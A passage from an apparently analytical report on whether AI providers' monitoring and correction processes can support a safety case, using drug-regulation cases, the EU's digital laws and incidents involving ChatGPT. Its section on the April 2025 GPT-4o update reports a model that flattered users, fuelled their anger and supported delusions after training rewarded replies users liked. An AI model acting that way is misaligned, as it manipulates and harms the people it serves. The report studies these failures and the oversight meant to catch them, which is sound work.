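Nearly four-fifths of this harm comes from problems that the provider did not notice, so at these values better detection would reduce it much more than a faster response would. Halving the undetected share would lower the expected total to 3,520, while halving the correction time would lower it only to 4,700.

The undetected share may be higher than 40% for a harm of this size. The quarterly survey in the process-adequacy statement would not reveal 10,400 added cases a year, since its detection limit is about 1.8 million. The provider would have to rely on screening conversations.

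More generally, let r be the weekly rate of harm, T the correction time in weeks, q the share of problems that go undetected and L the number of weeks that an undetected problem lasts. The expected harm per problem is:

r × [(1 − q) × T + q × L]

The figure of 5,240 cases is an average. A problem causes 1,800 cases if the provider finds it and 10,400 if it doesn't. If the provider's limit is 6,000 cases per problem, the average falls within it, but 40% of problems exceed it. To be 95% confident that a problem will stay within the limit, the provider would have to miss no more than 5% of problems.

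The formula also shows that whether nine weeks is adequate depends on the tolerance and the assumed worst rate of harm. If the yearly tolerance is 100,000 cases, a problem that lasts nine weeks uses up less than 2% of it at 200 cases a week, but exceeds it by 80,000 at 20,000 cases a week.

To find the worst rate, the provider could suppose that an update makes the assistant mishandle all of the million risky conversations it has each week. If each mishandled conversation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making someone ill, the update would cause ten cases a week and 90 before the fix. If the chance is 1 in 100, it would cause 10,000 a week and 90,000 before the fix, or 520,000 if nobody notices for a year. This chance is unknown, which is also why the outcome bound is so hard to support, and a provider can't avoid the problem by claiming process adequacy instead.

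Fast correction makes the unknown matter less. A problem that lasts nine weeks instead of a year can cause harm at almost six times the rate before it exceeds the same tolerance. But this helps only with problems the provider finds, and only if the harm stops when the fix arrives. Users who have become dependent may stay unwell after the fix. If the fix doesn't work and nobody checks, the harm continues.

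### How drug regulators check whether a fix worked

When a medicine turns out to have a serious side effect, regulators often keep it on the market and try to make its use safer. They may require warnings to doctors, cards for patients to carry or limits on who can receive the drug. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI* (2024) explains how companies in the EU should evaluate such measures. The agency separates three kinds of result:

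- **Knowledge:** the information reached the right doctors and patients, and they understood it.
- **Behaviour:** they acted on it, for example by no longer using the drug in patients at particular risk.
- **Health:** fewer patients suffered the side effect, or it harmed them less.

Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. Doctors can read a warning and ignore it. They can also follow it and move patients to a drug that is worse for them, so the agency may ask companies to look for unintended results too. For a chat assistant, releasing a new version to all users is like sending the warning, and better replies are like changed behaviour. OpenAI's reported reductions in undesired replies are evidence of changed behaviour. Stricter replies could also have an unintended result, such as driving distressed users to a less careful competitor.

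The agency wants companies to choose their indicators of success in advance and justify them. Companies can base thresholds on historical data or on how common the side effect is in similar populations. The agency's considerations include how serious the risk is, what alternatives patients have and how much risk society accepts, so drug companies need to define a tolerable level of risk too. If a measure misses its threshold, the company may have to investigate why, and regulators may intervene.

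An AI provider could use these categories, but the timetable would be too slow. The agency suggests a first evaluation after 12 to 24 months and a full one within four years. At 200 cases a week, waiting 12 months to learn that a fix had failed would mean another 10,400 cases, and by then the provider might have replaced the model several times.

Regulators usually apply these measures to every relevant patient at once, which often leaves no comparison group. The European Medicines Agency warns in its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI Addendum II* (2024) that a simple before-and-after comparison ignores trends already under way, and it prefers a series of measurements on either side of the change. Suppose an assistant's rate of bad replies falls from 10% to 8% to 6% in the three months before a fix, and to 4% in the month after. The monthly figures suggest that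 the fix changed nothing, because the rate was already falling by two percentage points a month. Comparing the 8% average before the fix with the 4% after it would make the fix seem to have halved the rate.

The agency also doesn't accept trends in side-effect reports as sufficient proof that a measure worked, even when they are compared with trends for alternative drugs. A warning can prompt doctors to report more cases, and reports often decline once a side effect is well known. Complaints about a chatbot could also rise and fall with news coverage. But unlike most drug regulators, an AI provider can create a comparison group by releasing a fix to a random half of its users first.

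### How often anyone measured the result

In the 2010s, European guidance already recommended measuring both process and outcomes, but few evaluations did. In *Risk Minimisation Evaluation with Process Indicators and Behavioural or Health Outcomes* (2020), a systematic review of European evaluations from 2011 to 2019, 18 of the 102 evaluations combined process indicators, such as whether doctors had received and understood the materials, with data on behaviour or health. Twelve of the 18 measured behavioural outcomes and nine measured health or safety outcomes, including three that measured both.

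There was hardly any evidence that good process led to good outcomes. Of the three evaluations that reported a correlation between process and outcomes, only one found that bad outcomes became less common as the process indicators improved, and that result could have been chance. Three evaluations are far too few to show that process doesn't matter, but a company can't cite them as evidence that good process scores mean less harm.

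Even the process scores were often mediocre. In the surveys the review covered, a median of 57% of health professionals and 56% of patients had received the materials, and the median for patients' knowledge was 47%. If a company had estimated how many people knew about the risk from the number of letters it sent, its estimate would have been far too high.

*A review of studies evaluating the effectiveness of risk minimisation measures* (Vora, Artime and colleagues, 2018) covered 19 European studies with a total of 42 indicators. The studies reported success on half of the indicators, but most had set no threshold in advance. Vora and colleagues, several of whom worked for the drug company Bayer, had no category for failure and counted indicators that missed their threshold as "inconclusive", along with those that had too little evidence. In a safety case, a missed threshold should count against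 the claim.

### Valproate, a fix that needed another fix

Valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, shows how much the choice of measurement matters. If a woman takes it during pregnancy, her child has roughly a 10% risk of birth defects and a 30% to 40% risk of developmental problems. In October 2014 the European Medicines Agency's safety committee recommended that doctors not prescribe it to women who could become pregnant unless other treatments were ineffective or intolerable. Companies then sent letters and educational materials.

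The information did not reach everyone who needed it. Prescribers had received communications in January 2015 and February 2016, but *Valproate and developmental disorders* (2017), a British safety notice, reported evidence that women were still unaware of the risk. *Latest clinical recommendations on valproate use for migraine prophylaxis in women* describes a survey that found prescribers' own knowledge and behaviour could be improved.

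*Effectiveness of risk minimisation measures for valproate* (Toussi, Shlaen and colleagues, 2020) compared medical records from before and after the measures in five countries to see whether prescribing had changed. Valproate's manufacturers ran the study and defined success as a rise in the share of new female users who had already tried another drug. The share rose from 66.4% to 72.4% in the UK and from 81.1% to 84.5% in Sweden, stayed about the same in Germany and Spain, and fell from 48.7% to 40.6% in France. Toussi and colleagues concluded that the measures had limited effectiveness.

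Their figures on pregnancy were more encouraging. Pregnancies exposed to valproate fell from 16.9 to 10.9 per 1,000 person-years in the UK and from 9.5 to 8.0 in Sweden. The main indicator measured only the share of new users who had tried something else first, so it could not show a fall in the number of new users. In France, where that indicator got worse, new valproate prescriptions for women aged 13 to 49 in the records fell by 40%. A provider that commits in advance to a poor indicator can therefore misjudge its own fix, even if it reports the result faithfully.

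It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the measures. *Secular Trends in the Use of Valproate‐Containing Medicines in Women* (Bellas, Català and colleagues, 2025) reports that new use among British women aged 12 to 55 fell from 287 to 37 per 100,000 person-years between 2010 and 2019, a period that began more than four years before the first measures. New use stayed stable in Germany, where the same European recommendations applied.

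Still, the number of exposed pregnancies is a much better proxy than anything an AI provider has. Doctors know roughly how often exposure injures a child, so they can estimate that six fewer exposed pregnancies would mean about 0.6 fewer children with birth defects, if all the pregnancies end in a birth. A provider that halves its number of bad replies can't do the same calculation.

The case also shows how long a decision can take after people suspect that a fix has failed. According to the European Medicines Agency, France requested a new review on 8 March 2017, and the agency's safety committee made its recommendation on 8 February 2018. The review began because of concerns that the earlier measures had not been effective enough, according to the agency's *PRAC recommends new measures to avoid valproate exposure in pregnancy*. The European Commission issued a binding decision on 31 May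 2018, according to the Irish parliament's website (Oireachtas, 2018). The decision banned valproate for migraine and bipolar disorder during pregnancy, and for women able to have children unless they met the conditions of a pregnancy prevention programme.

The decision alone took almost 15 months and came more than three and a half years after the committee's first recommendation. Anyone can work this out because the authorities published the dates. An AI provider could let outsiders check its correction time by publishing when each serious problem began, when the provider noticed it, when it decided to act and when the fix took effect.

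## How have monitoring and response held up when tested?

Logs of past alarms and decisions would be the best evidence of how well a provider's monitoring works, but outsiders mostly have to rely on incidents that became public. Those incidents over-represent failures, because a provider that quickly notices and fixes a problem has little reason to tell anyone. If it quietly corrected 95 of 100 problems and the other five became scandals, the public would see only the five failures. The public record also omits unnoticed failures, so nobody can calculate a provider's failure rate from it.

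Public cases can still show where monitoring and response fail. They test whether a provider noticed a particular problem and dealt with it, but they don't measure aggregate harm. Neither a quick response to one bad update nor a single terrible failure shows how many people became ill.

### The flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered its users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as the company admitted in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which gives this sequence of events:

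| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before release | Automated tests look good and trial users like the new version, but some expert testers say it feels slightly off |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the release |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as it should; late that night it changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
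| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

The checks before release failed. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. Testing each change separately could not reveal a problem that only the combination caused.

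None of the tests OpenAI ran before each release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company also tried the new version on a small number of users, but that trial measured whether they liked it. People often like flattery, so the assistant could score better by being more sycophantic.

The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. Some disliked the change in tone, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no rule for what to do when experts were uneasy but the numbers looked good, so managers had to decide case by case. They relied on the numbers, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

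OpenAI responded quickly after release. It noticed the problem within about three days, acted the same day and had restored the old version by about the fifth day. The process-adequacy statement for the invented assistant implied a correction time of about nine weeks. If an update caused 200 cases of illness a week, correcting it in five days would limit the total to about 140 cases, compared with 1,800 over nine weeks.

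However, this problem was unusually easy to notice. The change was sudden, it reached everyone at once, and anybody could show it to others with a screenshot. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery, including support for outright delusions, and growing concern among AI experts and former executives. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was watching, but doesn't separate what its own monitoring found from what users were already complaining about. The problem was also easy to fix, because OpenAI could restore the previous version. Widespread emotional dependence would be harder to notice and harder to fix.

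The five days may also be the wrong measure. In March 2025, a month before the update, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe these emails as one of the first signs that the product was destabilising some of its users. The April update cannot have caused them. Reversing it removed a sudden increase in flattery, but may have returned users to a model that was already harming some of them. GPT-4o's poor results in Transluce's later tests are consistent with this, although Transluce tested it outside the ChatGPT app.

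If the March emails were the first warning of the problem that OpenAI addressed with its October 2025 model, OpenAI took more than six months to correct it. The emails did not prove that anyone was ill, and OpenAI may have made smaller improvements in between. A provider that compares each version only with the previous one can detect a sudden increase in harm but miss a level of harm that was always too high.

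It is also hard to tell how much the repair helped, because OpenAI does not report how often the model flattered users before the update, during it or after the reversal. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. These changes are sensible, but a record of launches that OpenAI delayed because of them, despite good results with users, would be better evidence that they work.

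### The account OpenAI closed before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, software that scans ChatGPT for misuse flagged an account belonging to a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Over several days, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. The software looks for possible support for violence, among other things, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

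CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports OpenAI's confirmation that its staff considered telling the police about the account. Some employees thought the user's messages pointed to real violence and wanted to report them, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI's leaders decided against it and closed the account without telling anyone outside the company.

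The teenager continued with a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on material from her chat history, describes repeated conversations about firearms between June 2025 and February 2026, and others about suicide and mass shootings. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself.

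OpenAI found the second account only after the authorities identified her. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on technology policy. The public learned of the closed account from the Wall Street Journal 11 days after the shooting.

Detection worked on the first account once the user had written enough to trigger it. Software flagged the messages, and some of the people who read them recognised the danger. The response then failed. OpenAI did not tell the police, and closing the account, the only action it took, did not stop the user from coming back. The ban may even have made her harder to monitor, because the new account lacked the history that had alarmed the reviewers.

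Nobody seems to have checked whether the ban worked. A provider could do this by looking for new accounts that share a device, payment method or writing style with a banned one, although such searches would invade privacy and sometimes identify the wrong person. It could also ask staff to pose as banned users and try to return. If most of them succeed within a day, the number of accounts it has closed is little evidence that its bans keep people out.

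OpenAI's own later standard implies that it should have called the police in June 2025, though we can't know whether a call would have prevented the attack. The company has said it would refer the same account today, Mint reports. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company notifies the police when conversations show an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It now applies this test flexibly, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a weapon and a time. Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

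Who decided not to alert the police is now disputed in court. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by a political strategist, overruled recommendations to alert them. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the people responsible for safety lacked the authority to act on what they found, but if it is false, they may have had that authority and misjudged the case. These problems would need quite different remedies, and a log of who decided what, and why, would show which remedy OpenAI needed.

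There is a reasonable argument for keeping referrals rare. Mint reports that OpenAI typically made about 15 to 30 a year, and that its investigators pushed for many more at a meeting in the summer of 2025. The legal team argued for more privacy, and the company pointed out that police who arrive unannounced can distress a young person and their family.

Suppose reviewers find 10,000 alarming accounts a year, and ten of those users will go on to attack someone. If the provider refers every account to the police, they will investigate 9,990 people who would never have attacked anyone. If reviewers can narrow the list to 100 accounts that include five of the attackers, the police will investigate 95 people needlessly and won't hear about the other five attackers. The provider has to balance these two errors, and it should decide how before a frightening case arises.

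It also has to judge its rule on all the cases, not only the ones that end badly. At the same meeting, OpenAI staff reviewed the case of a Tennessee student whom the company had reported because he or she seemed to be planning a school shooting. They also debated the case of a Texas teenager who role-played a shooting at his own school in detail. OpenAI did not report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. That doesn't prove the decision was right, nor does Tumbler Ridge prove that everyone with a similar account will kill. To evaluate the rule, outsiders would need to know how many accounts reviewers considered, how many they referred, and what happened afterward in the cases they referred and the ones they didn't.

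The Tumbler Ridge shooting also differs from diffuse harms because it was a distinct event with a known perpetrator, and specific messages gave warning of it. A provider that can fail to act on a warning its own staff recognised may well find it harder to act on a small rise in a survey score. But the shooting provides no evidence about how many users become depressed, dependent or deluded.

### Alerts that did not reach parents

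In autumn 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let parents link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. Parents can't read the conversations, so OpenAI relies on software and trained reviewers to pick out the rare ones that parents should know about.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, tested the teenage version of ChatGPT in 2026. It published its findings in October, within a day or so of OpenAI's reassuring report on how teenagers use the product. According to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, the group found failures in five key areas after extensive testing and called the product an unacceptable risk. One failure was that the suicide safeguards did not alert parents, as Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

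This is close to the planted test that a provider could run on itself, with the advantage that the testers did not work for the company. Even a small test like this can be informative when the result is bad. Suppose testers hold five conversations that should each trigger an alert, and no alert arrives. If the alerts worked half the time, they would miss all five only about 3% of the time. The testers could be 95% confident that the alerts miss at least 55% of such conversations.

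When a parent doesn't receive an alert, that alone doesn't show which of five steps failed. ChatGPT has to treat the account as a teenager's, a parent has to link to it, the software has to flag the conversation, a reviewer has to agree, and the message has to reach the parent. If the steps fail independently, a provider could report 90% reliability for each one while only 59% of alerts reach parents.

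OpenAI's reply concerned account activation, the first part of this chain. A test on an account without active alerts is weak evidence about whether the software can recognise a suicidal teenager. It is still some evidence about the safeguard as a whole, because real families can also leave the setup unfinished. A provider that relies on parental alerts should therefore publish the share of teenagers' accounts on which alerts are active. If that share were 20%, even perfect software would leave the other 80% without this protection.

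Even a perfect delivery rate also wouldn't show that alerts help. Some parents would respond well, but others might punish the teenager or not know what to do. Teenagers who knew about the alerts might take their worries to another chatbot. To learn whether alerts help, a provider would have to follow up with families afterward, ideally with their consent and with help from clinicians.

### Rofecoxib, a drug that added to a common illness

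The arthritis painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is a case in which somebody could estimate the total harm. American regulators approved it in May 1999. It was meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs, but it caused heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one would have had no particular reason to suspect the painkiller.

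The first strong warning came from a randomised trial called VIGOR, which Merck designed to study stomach problems. Bombardier and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. About 8,000 patients took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller, for a median of nine months. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen.

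VIGOR had no placebo group, so the gap in heart attacks might have arisen because rofecoxib caused them or because naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. To account for the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Comparing two versions of an AI assistant likewise leaves it unclear whether one causes harm or the other prevents it.

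Regulators added information about the heart risk to rofecoxib's label in April 2002, and Merck kept selling the drug. Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004, after a second trial, APPROVe, compared it with a placebo in about 2,600 people with a history of bowel polyps. Of the patients on rofecoxib, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. Allowing for how long each patient took part, the drug nearly doubled the risk.

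The drug had been on sale for more than five years. David Graham, a scientist at the American drug regulator, and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that it had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They combined the relative risks from Merck's trials with the amount pharmacies had dispensed and the normal rate of heart attacks among people who take such painkillers. Estimates of that normal rate ranged from about 8 to about 12 per 1,000 people a year, which explains most of the spread in the estimated number of cases.

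An AI provider would use the same kind of multiplication for an outcome bound. Graham and his colleagues could do it because randomised trials had measured how much the drug raised the risk. Their estimate still depends on assumptions, notably that people who took the drug in ordinary life had the same relative increase in risk as the trial patients.

Even the higher estimate comes to only about 26,000 cases a year. Americans were then having more than a million heart attacks and coronary deaths annually, so the drug would have raised the national total by roughly 2%. Changes in smoking, diet and treatment could easily hide a rise of that size, so regulators would not have seen a clear warning in national statistics.

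Most of the delay came after the first warning. In a 2004 paper in *The Lancet*, Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the randomised trials of rofecoxib to see when the evidence had become convincing. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among about 20,700 patients, and patients on rofecoxib had 2.3 times the risk of those in the comparison groups (95% interval 1.2 to 4.3). Merck sold the drug for another 45 months. If use had been steady while the drug was on the market, about 70% of the excess cases, or 62,000 to 98,000, would have occurred after the end of 2000.

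Faster detection would therefore have prevented much less harm than a faster decision. The reverse is true in the worked example for the chat assistant, where most of the harm came from problems the provider never noticed.

### How European regulators judge whether safeguards work

The European Union's Digital Services Act is meant to make large platforms deal with such risks before anyone has counted the people harmed. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess their systemic risks every year, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Independent auditors check their compliance. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

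Part of the law requires safeguards to be "effective", so a platform must have a safeguard and be able to defend the view that it works. This requirement is something like a process-adequacy claim. Two cases involving TikTok suggest that regulators can act much faster when a procedure is missing than when it is ineffective.

In April 2024 TikTok launched a programme in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos and inviting friends. The European Commission worried that it could be addictive, especially for children, and objected that TikTok had not done the risk assessment the law required before launch. It opened formal proceedings on 22 April. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The Commission could act on the missing assessment without having to measure how many people had become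 addicted.

The case against TikTok's main app took much longer. The Commission opened it in February 2024 and announced preliminary findings on addictive design on 6 February 2026. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. In its view, TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

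The Commission also argued that TikTok's existing safeguards did not work, because users could easily dismiss the tools for limiting screen time and parents needed extra time and skill to set up the parental controls. TikTok called the Commission's account of its platform categorically false and said it would challenge the findings.

This evidence covers the design of the safeguards and how people use them. It doesn't include a count of people who became ill or an estimate of how much illness TikTok caused. It is still fairly strong evidence against a claim that the safeguards are effective, because a reminder that most people dismiss probably won't change their habits. It is weaker evidence of harm, because someone who opens an app often may be using it compulsively or may just be talking to friends.

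TikTok could answer part of the criticism by withholding its reminders from a random half of willing adult users and comparing how long the two halves stay on the app. The same kind of experiment would suit ChatGPT's reminders to take a break.

The Commission issued preliminary findings on Instagram and Facebook in July 2026, and further ones on TikTok in November. Preliminary findings set out the Commission's case, and the company can then inspect the evidence and respond. The findings don't establish that the company broke the law, and the Commission can impose a fine only in a final decision.

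The risk reports that the Act requires platforms to publish should contain the missing evidence of effectiveness. The first reports came out in late 2024. In March 2025, a coalition called the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group reviewed them and complained that they gave outsiders too little data to verify whether the safeguards worked. It also found that the reports concentrated on what users post and paid too little attention to risks from the platforms' design. The coalition's members campaign for stricter enforcement, so they are not neutral. But a platform with good evidence could refute the complaint about missing data by publishing that evidence.

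These gaps matter for chat assistants because almost all the risk comes from the product's own design. A provider that copied the platforms' approach might describe its crisis filters, reminders and parental controls at length without reporting how often they changed what happened to users.

By at least one measure, ChatGPT is big enough for the Act's strictest duties. OpenAI reported that an average of about 120 million people a month in the EU used ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold. But the Commission must first designate a service, which then has four months to comply. When OpenAI published the figure in October 2025, the Commission said it was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT.

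The scope of any designation would matter as much as its date. The strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines, and it is not obvious that a chat assistant is either one. If the Commission designated only ChatGPT's search feature, OpenAI might have to assess the risks of how it presents web results but not the risks of ChatGPT's long, personal conversations with distressed users.

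## Is a process claim a safety argument or a deferral?

A provider might have sensitive alarms, clear lines of authority and a good record of fast repairs without having shown that its assistant is safe enough. The claim "We will find serious harm and correct it in time" can be a good reason to expect that harm will stay tolerable, or it can be a *deferral*, a claim that puts off the question of safety. The wording may be the same in both cases, so we have to look at the evidence behind the claim and the kind of harm involved to tell which it is.

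### The case for calling it a deferral

The simplest reason to doubt process claims comes from Buhl and colleagues, who say a safety case has to argue that the system poses no unacceptable risk. A provider that reports testing its system with the best available techniques has described its work but not what the work achieved. The requirement reflects the history of safety cases. Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to tell companies which design rules to follow. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole.

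The same difficulty arises when a company follows its own rules. Many AI developers have a safety framework, which is a plan for assessing and reducing the risks of their models. Buhl and colleagues expect a developer to justify its framework as well as follow it. A provider that carries out its monitoring plan perfectly still has to show that the plan was the right one.

Software engineers have argued about this question for decades. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, sorts safety functions into four levels according to how rarely they must fail. A function in continuous use may fail dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours at the most lenient level, and at most once in 100 million hours at the strictest. Nobody can test software for 100 million hours before release, so the standard instead prescribes development methods, which are more rigorous at the stricter levels.

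In *Software safety*, Habli and colleagues describe a "large inductive gap" between following such methods and achieving the failure rate. They cite the safety engineer Felix Redmill, who wrote that the prescribed methods rest on value judgements and that even following them carefully may not achieve the target. They also cite John McDermid, who found that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce software that fails less often, though he did not consider his assessment conclusive. DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, includes a warning that its software levels do not imply a failure rate.

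In practice, an engineer who needs to know how often the software will fail learns only that its developers followed the process. Habli and colleagues consider this answer of little relevance to the safety of the whole system. A regulator has the same problem when they ask how many people an assistant makes ill and receive a description of the screening programme.

These criticisms weaken the claim "we screen conversations every day" more than they weaken a process-adequacy claim. Buhl and colleagues accept "the safeguards are sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk" as a claim about outcomes, and "our monitoring is good enough to find serious harm and correct it in time" has the same form. A process-adequacy claim can therefore belong in a safety case, but it needs more support than proof that the monitoring took place.

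### What good process can contribute

Habli and colleagues do treat process evidence as important. Their example is a safety argument for an air-to-air missile in which two differently designed software components guard against a premature launch. Tests and mathematical analysis provide the evidence that each component works. Process evidence gives reasons to trust those results, for example that the testers were independent of the designers, chose their test cases systematically and tested the final version of the code. Without such reasons, even an impressive test result may be very weak evidence.

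Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, suggest asking three questions about any piece of evidence:

1. Can this type of evidence support the claim?
2. Can this particular item support it?
3. Can we trust the way people produced it?

Suppose a provider claims that its assistant adds fewer than 100,000 cases of illness a year. Transcripts are the wrong type of evidence, because they don't record who falls ill. A health survey is the right type, but one of 50,000 users is too small, because the smallest increase it could detect is about 18 times the claimed limit. Good process can only improve how well the survey is carried out. The provider could hire an independent team and follow up with everyone who stopped answering, and the survey would still be too small.

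Hawkins and Kelly also suggest that when the evidence for a claim is too weak, one option is to change the claim to something the evidence can support, but they warn that the broader claims above it may then lose their support. A provider does this when it replaces "the assistant adds fewer than 100,000 cases" with "we monitor for added cases". The provider can easily prove the new claim, but it no longer has a reason to conclude that the assistant is safe enough. A provider can defer the safety argument in this way even when everything it says is true.

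*Clear, Compelling Arguments* offers a stronger defence of process. It argues that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that testing is only one step in that work. It criticises AI safety cases that rely on tests at release, and says developers should keep assessing safety until they retire the system. A provider can fairly reply to critics that monitoring belongs in any safety argument of this kind.

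The comparison also exposes a weakness, because a provider that doesn't know how conversations make people ill can't explain how most of its decisions reduce that risk. Engineers can explain how a stronger fan blade reduces the risk from a bird strike because they know how the strike damages an engine.

### Why regulators require management processes

Regulating process is defensible when nobody can measure results. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, point out that a regulator can tell companies which technology to use, what results to achieve or how to plan and manage their work. The last approach, which they call management-based regulation, requires a company to analyse its own hazards and write a plan for dealing with them. Chat assistants meet both of the conditions under which Coglianese and Lazer argue this approach is most useful: results are expensive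 to measure, and companies differ too much, or change too quickly, for one technical rule to suit them all.

The food safety example is quite close to a diffuse harm. American health officials estimated that unsafe food caused about 76 million illnesses and 5,000 deaths a year, but it was hard to trace contamination to a particular plant. Inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, so they could not detect microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore ordered meat and poultry companies to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each company identifies the steps at which it can control a hazard, sets a limit for each step and monitors it. If a step exceeds its limit, the company must find the cause, prevent a repeat and keep the affected food off the market.

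Many companies did this badly. The department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44 of them, usually because the plant had not finished analysing its hazards. Three years after similar rules for seafood took effect, most fish processors' plans still did not comply.

Food nevertheless seems to have become safer. *Salmonella* contamination fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the type of meat, and infections from the seven bacteria that officials tracked fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after figures don't account for other causes. They describe a similar problem in Massachusetts, where companies had to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals. The state's toxic emissions fell faster than the national average, but so did emissions in many nearby states that had no comparable programme.

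This is a decent argument for requiring companies to have processes, but it doesn't show that a particular company's product is safe. If a regulator can't measure results, requiring companies to look for hazards may be the best rule available, but a company could obey that rule and still sell contaminated meat. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that a prescribed process doesn't guarantee good results. They add that regulators who can't set performance standards may also struggle to judge what good management is.

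The food regulators also tested meat for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, which are known to make people ill, so they had some way to check whether the companies' plans worked. AI regulators lack such a check because nobody has a comparable test for conversations.

Companies may also have a reason not to look for hazards. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a company that sees a 10% chance that an internal study will reveal a way to save $1 million. It also sees a 10% chance that the study will reveal a public benefit that the regulator will make it spend $2 million to provide. The study would lose the company $100,000 on average, before counting the cost of the study, so the company doesn't do it. An AI provider that would have to withdraw a popular model after a bad survey has a similar incentive to keep its surveys small. A regulator that requires monitoring should therefore specify how small a harm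 the monitoring must be able to detect.

### What EU law asks of AI providers

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. To show that they comply, they can follow the safety chapter of a code of practice released in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that it may shape what people expect of AI developers around the world.

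Companies that sign the code promise more than a process. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk, judging whether the model's systemic risks meet them, and using that judgement to decide whether to go ahead. They also commit to safeguards that keep the risks acceptable throughout the model's life. A signatory that reports only that it monitors its model has therefore not done everything it committed to do. But each company sets its own criteria, so it could choose a tolerance it knows it can meet.

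Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also recognise that appropriate measures will often need to match at least the state of the art. This is a weak standard for diffuse harm. If the best survey to date would miss a million added cases, a provider could match it and still not know whether its assistant was safe enough.

It is also doubtful whether these duties cover the harms of a chat assistant. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) explains that the code specifies four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Flattery might count as manipulation, although accidental flattery fits that category awkwardly. Emotional dependence and a narrowing of belief don't clearly belong to any of the four. Signatories must also look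 for other risks, including risks to public health and to society as a whole, so these harms could still enter the assessment. Hacker and colleagues are unsure whether companies will consider these other risks in practice.

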